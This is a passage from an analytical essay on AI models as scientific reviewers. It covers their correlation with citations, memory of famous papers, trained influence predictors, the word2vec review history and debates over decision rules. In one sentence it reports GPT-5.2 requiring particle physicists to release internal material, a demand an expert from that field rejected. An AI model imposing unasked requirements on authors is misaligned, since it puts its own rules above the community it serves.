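| Disruption | −0.09 | −0.21 for the most negative model |
| Human scores | | below 0.16 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is both the best and the most negative model. Akella and colleagues write that model scores correlate more strongly with these later measures than with human scores. That is true of gpt-oss-120b's correlation with citations, but the correlations with novelty and conventionality are no larger than those with human scores.

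The citation result is evidence against a strict version of the convention hypothesis. Suppose gpt-oss-120b's scores were related to citations only through the reviewers' shared opinion. Their correlation with citations would then be at most

0.16 × 0.14 / R,

where R is the reliability of the average human score, meaning the correlation between the averages of two separate panels. The full dataset has 2.8 reviews per paper, so R is between about 0.4 and 0.6, depending on which ICLR figure for agreement between two reviewers one uses. This gives a correlation of 0.04 to 0.06, far below 0.21. The model's scores must therefore contain information about citations that the reviewers' shared opinion lacks.

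It is less clear that the model predicts citations better than people do. Akella and colleagues give no margins of error, but a later experiment on the same subset used 976 papers for one model and 339 for gpt-oss-120b. The difference between 0.21 and 0.14 would have a margin of error of about 0.08 with 976 papers or 0.13 with 339. The model is also the best of nine. For identifying papers in the top 1% of their field by citations, its AUC was 0.600, against 0.573 for human reviewers and 0.526 for Qwen3-Next, another of the nine.

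The subset also has an unusually high share of top-1% papers. When Akella and colleagues used low score thresholds, at which the models call nearly every paper a hit, F1 for the top 1% was about 0.52. Calling every paper a hit gives an F1 of 2a / (1 + a), where a is the share of top-1% papers in the subset, so that share must have been about 35%. The results may not apply to ordinary submissions.

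### A taste for conventional work

The extra information may come from a preference for familiar kinds of research, which often attract citations quickly because many people work on them. The disruption index, which runs from −1 to 1, is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on, and low when they cite both. Human reviewers gave slightly lower scores to disruptive papers, and gpt-oss-120b's scores showed this pattern more strongly.

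The length of the reference list could also produce this result. When a paper cites more earlier work, later papers are more likely to share at least one of its references, which lowers its disruption index. A model that gives higher scores for a thorough discussion of earlier work would therefore appear to penalize disruption.

The novelty and conventionality measures also come from the reference list. They are based on a method by Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013), which compares how often pairs of journals appear together in reference lists with how often they would by chance. A paper is conventional if the median over all its pairs is high. Its novelty depends on its most unusual pairs, and a *low* value means more novelty. Akella and colleagues don't state whether they reversed this scale. If they didn't, the models favored familiar combinations by both measures and people favored unusual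 ones, which would explain why two seemingly opposite measures have the same sign. If they did, the models slightly favored both novel and conventional work.

### Memory of famous papers

The model may also have learned from its training data which papers became famous. Only papers from 2020 or earlier had a full five years of citations by December 2025, and gpt-oss-120b came out in 2025, so its training data probably included many later papers that cite and praise the successful ones. Akella and colleagues didn't test for this.

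Language models' memory of papers can predict citations about as well as human scores did in Akella and colleagues' data, even when the models have not judged the papers. In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) asked 17 language models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. Papers that the models remembered better tended to have more citations by May 2026, with a correlation of 0.15.

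The correlation was 0.06 among the 2023 papers and 0.19 among the 2024 papers. The overall correlation is higher than the average of these two weighted by number of papers, probably because older papers had more time to become both remembered and cited. The 2024 papers had almost no citations when the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised their citation counts, though they may have picked up early discussion. The questions about authors worked best. Because the wrong answers were other prominent researchers in the field, a model might also have picked a name it associated with the topic, without remembering the paper.

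### Models trained to predict influence

Several 2026 projects train models to predict influence directly, and the largest of them tests for memory. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained a model called Scientific Judge to read the two titles and abstracts, reason about them and pick the more cited paper, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The results for the version based on Qwen3-30B were:

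| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Which paper has more citations (up to 2024) | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Which paper has more citations (2025) | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Which ICLR submission has higher review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Which paper has more online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Training also helped on papers that appeared after the base models' release. Those papers can't have been in the base models' training data, so memory can't fully explain the gains. In two further tests, the two Qwen3 models improved by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs of papers linked to the same researcher and pairs on closely matched topics, so they had learned more than to recognise well-known groups or popular topics.

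The accuracies look higher than they would be on random pairs. If scores and citations are normally distributed, 83% on random pairs would correspond to a correlation of 0.86 with citations, which is implausible for a model that reads only abstracts. Pairs with a large difference in citations are much easier to rank. The ICLR pairs must also have had large differences in scores, because even a perfect predictor of the reviewers' shared opinion would get only about 80% on random pairs from ICLR 2025.

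Some of the gain comes from learning to answer consistently. Tong and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right paper both times. A model that always picks whichever paper comes first would score 0%. The smallest model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but a model that guessed at random and kept the same answer in both orders would score 50%, so most of the increase probably doesn't reflect scientific judgment.

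Scientific Judge also provides the best available test on fields with other conventions. Tong and colleagues trained some versions only on computer science papers and tested them on other fields as well:

| Base model | Before training | Trained on computer science only | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1% | 68.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% |

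Training on computer science alone worked as well as training on all the data for Qwen2.5-32B, but gave only about half of the improvement for the two Qwen3 models. At least some of what the models learn therefore applies across several fields, but the results don't show whether this shared part is importance itself or something like the appeal of a broadly useful method.

Scientific Judge learned from citations, not reviews, but it also became better at predicting ICLR scores. Reviewers and later readers must therefore value some of the same things, and these are visible in a title and abstract. This is the most direct evidence for the significance hypothesis. But an abstract doesn't contain enough information to check whether a result is true. The citations of 2025 papers also cover only a year or so, and the model improved at predicting online attention too, so it may mainly have learned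 what interests researchers now.

*SciImpact* (2026) tested 11 models on seven kinds of scientific impact. A trained model with only 4 billion parameters had the best average result and was competitive with leading proprietary models. The success of such a small model makes it less likely that the task requires a deep understanding of the research.

Other systems use information from outside the text. *LLM4Impact* (2026) predicts citations from the abstract, authors, institutions, venue, references and citation network. Such a forecast can be accurate because famous authors attract readers, in which case it reveals little about how well the model judges the work. *MIRAI* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the text alone also carries "substantial signal" about future influence.

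### The case of word2vec

Word2vec, a method for representing words as vectors, is a popular example of reviewers missing an important idea. ICLR rejected one word2vec paper in 2013, and NeurIPS honoured a different one ten years later, though the story is usually told as if they were the same paper.

The first was *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. Its lead author, Tomas Mikolov, says in a statement published by CIIRC, the Czech institute where he leads a team, that ICLR rejected it. But the bibliography dblp lists Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) as an ICLR workshop poster. ICLR had a conference track with full reviewing and a workshop track with light reviewing. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2013 Venue Overview*, 23 of the 67 submissions became conference papers, 32 ended up in the workshop and 12 were rejected outright. ICLR probably rejected the paper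 for the conference track and accepted it for the workshop.

The honoured paper is a sequel, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues. NeurIPS accepted it in 2013 and gave it the Test of Time award in 2023. Its public NeurIPS reviews were favourable, but none of the three reviewers predicted anything like its eventual influence. One described its contributions as "incremental extensions" and would not call them "significantly original".

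Two reviewers objected that the paper compared its word vectors with older ones trained on much less data, in some cases 30 times less. They were right by the usual, sensible conventions of fair comparison. Mikolov and his co-authors replied that their method was valuable because it was fast enough to learn from so much more text. That speed helped make the method widely used.

A current model would probably give the rejected paper a high score whether it had learned to judge significance or only to follow reviewing conventions, because its training data includes text written after the paper became famous. Scoring the paper higher than the reviewers of 2013 did would therefore be no evidence of foresight. Removing the title and names wouldn't help much, since the method and examples are so well known. Even if the model didn't recognise the paper, its training data would include later research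 showing that learning word vectors from large amounts of text works. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before the paper, or a new paper whose influence nobody knows yet.

Word2vec is also an example people chose because it succeeded. A reviewer who accepted every unusual paper would have accepted it, along with many that had little influence.

### Is significance a community's valuation?

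Tong and colleagues argue that learning a community's preferences is learning something real. They cite David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Immanuel Kant's idea of taste as a shared sense that takes account of how others would judge. On this view, a scientific result is significant because other researchers find it worth using and building on, so someone who could predict their judgment would know much of what there is to know about its significance. The ICLR chairs similarly describe significance as a matter of a community's taste.

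If this is right, judging significance and following reviewing conventions partly overlap. A reviewer who asks whether anyone will use a method is following a convention and also estimating the method's significance. Human scores correlate with later citations, and a model that learns to predict the scores learns part of that relationship too.

The argument is stronger for the community's lasting judgment than for its first reaction. Hume's example of a lasting verdict was Homer, whom readers still admired after two thousand years. A conference review is the opinion of a few people who often have several papers to read, and in the 2014 data, the correlation between reviewers' shared opinion and citations was only about 0.4. The community turned down the first word2vec paper but soon adopted the method, so a model that had perfectly learned the initial judgment would have been wrong about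 the later one.

A research community can also value a false result. Researchers may cite an exciting finding for years before anyone discovers an error, and until then a model that predicts their interest would seem to have excellent judgment. Tests of how well a model predicts influence should therefore be paired with checks of the research itself.

Models' scores also seem to depend partly on conventions that don't help the community, as the penalty for heavy hedging suggests. The community's values also can't justify GPT-5.2's requirement that particle physicists release their internal material, because an expert from that community rejected that requirement.

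### From a signal to a decision rule

A score can contain information about significance and still be a bad basis for decisions. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, distinguishes two uses of automated checks. Integrity filtering looks for basic problems, such as plagiarism, invented references or results that the paper's own code doesn't reproduce. Epistemic filtering uses signals such as replication, preregistration or robustness to judge how valuable the research is.

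Hullman argues that developers often move from the first use to the second without justifying the step. A false result can replicate reliably if every replication shares the same measurement error, and a real effect can fail to replicate in a small study. She also cites Copernicus's model of the solar system, which was simpler than the older one but at first less accurate, so a filter based on accuracy would have removed it. Drawing on the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Helen Longino, she doubts that any fixed set of signals could identify good science in every context, because scientific standards conflict and depend on a community's values.

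She therefore wants developers to specify what a signal is supposed to reveal, which decision it should affect, and what would have to be true for it to improve that decision. She also wants them to describe how reviewers could misread it and how authors might adapt to it. Her example uses a statistical model of psychology studies, in which knowing whether a result was statistically significant or had replicated helped to identify studies with a strong signal relative to the noise, but didn't improve decisions about whether an effect's direction was correct.

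The same approach shows how much the decision matters for review scores. Suppose the scores correlate with later citation impact at 0.29, as estimated above for all NeurIPS 2014 submissions, and both are normally distributed:

| Decision | Result |
|---|---|
| Reject the third of papers with the lowest scores | Loses about one in seven of the papers that would be in the most cited 5% |
| Give awards to the 5% with the highest scores | About one in seven of the winners will be in the most cited 5% |

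The first rule keeps most of the papers that later succeed, while the second mostly rewards papers that don't. Whether losing one in seven of the most influential papers is acceptable depends on how much reviewing time the first rule saves and how easily those papers could find another venue, neither of which an agreement test measures.

These figures also depend on the assumption that authors don't respond to the rule. Hullman expects them to put more effort into whatever the reviewer rewards and less into things it can't detect, such as better theory. In her blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, she writes that checks built into reviewing "stop being neutral diagnostics and become policy levers". Baumann and colleagues want conferences to wait until AI reviewers can't be gamed. Hullman thinks that won't happen, because authors can optimise for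 any measurable stand-in for quality. She also doesn't think leaving the final decision to people is enough, since reviewers who are short of time tend to rely on whatever the system gives them.
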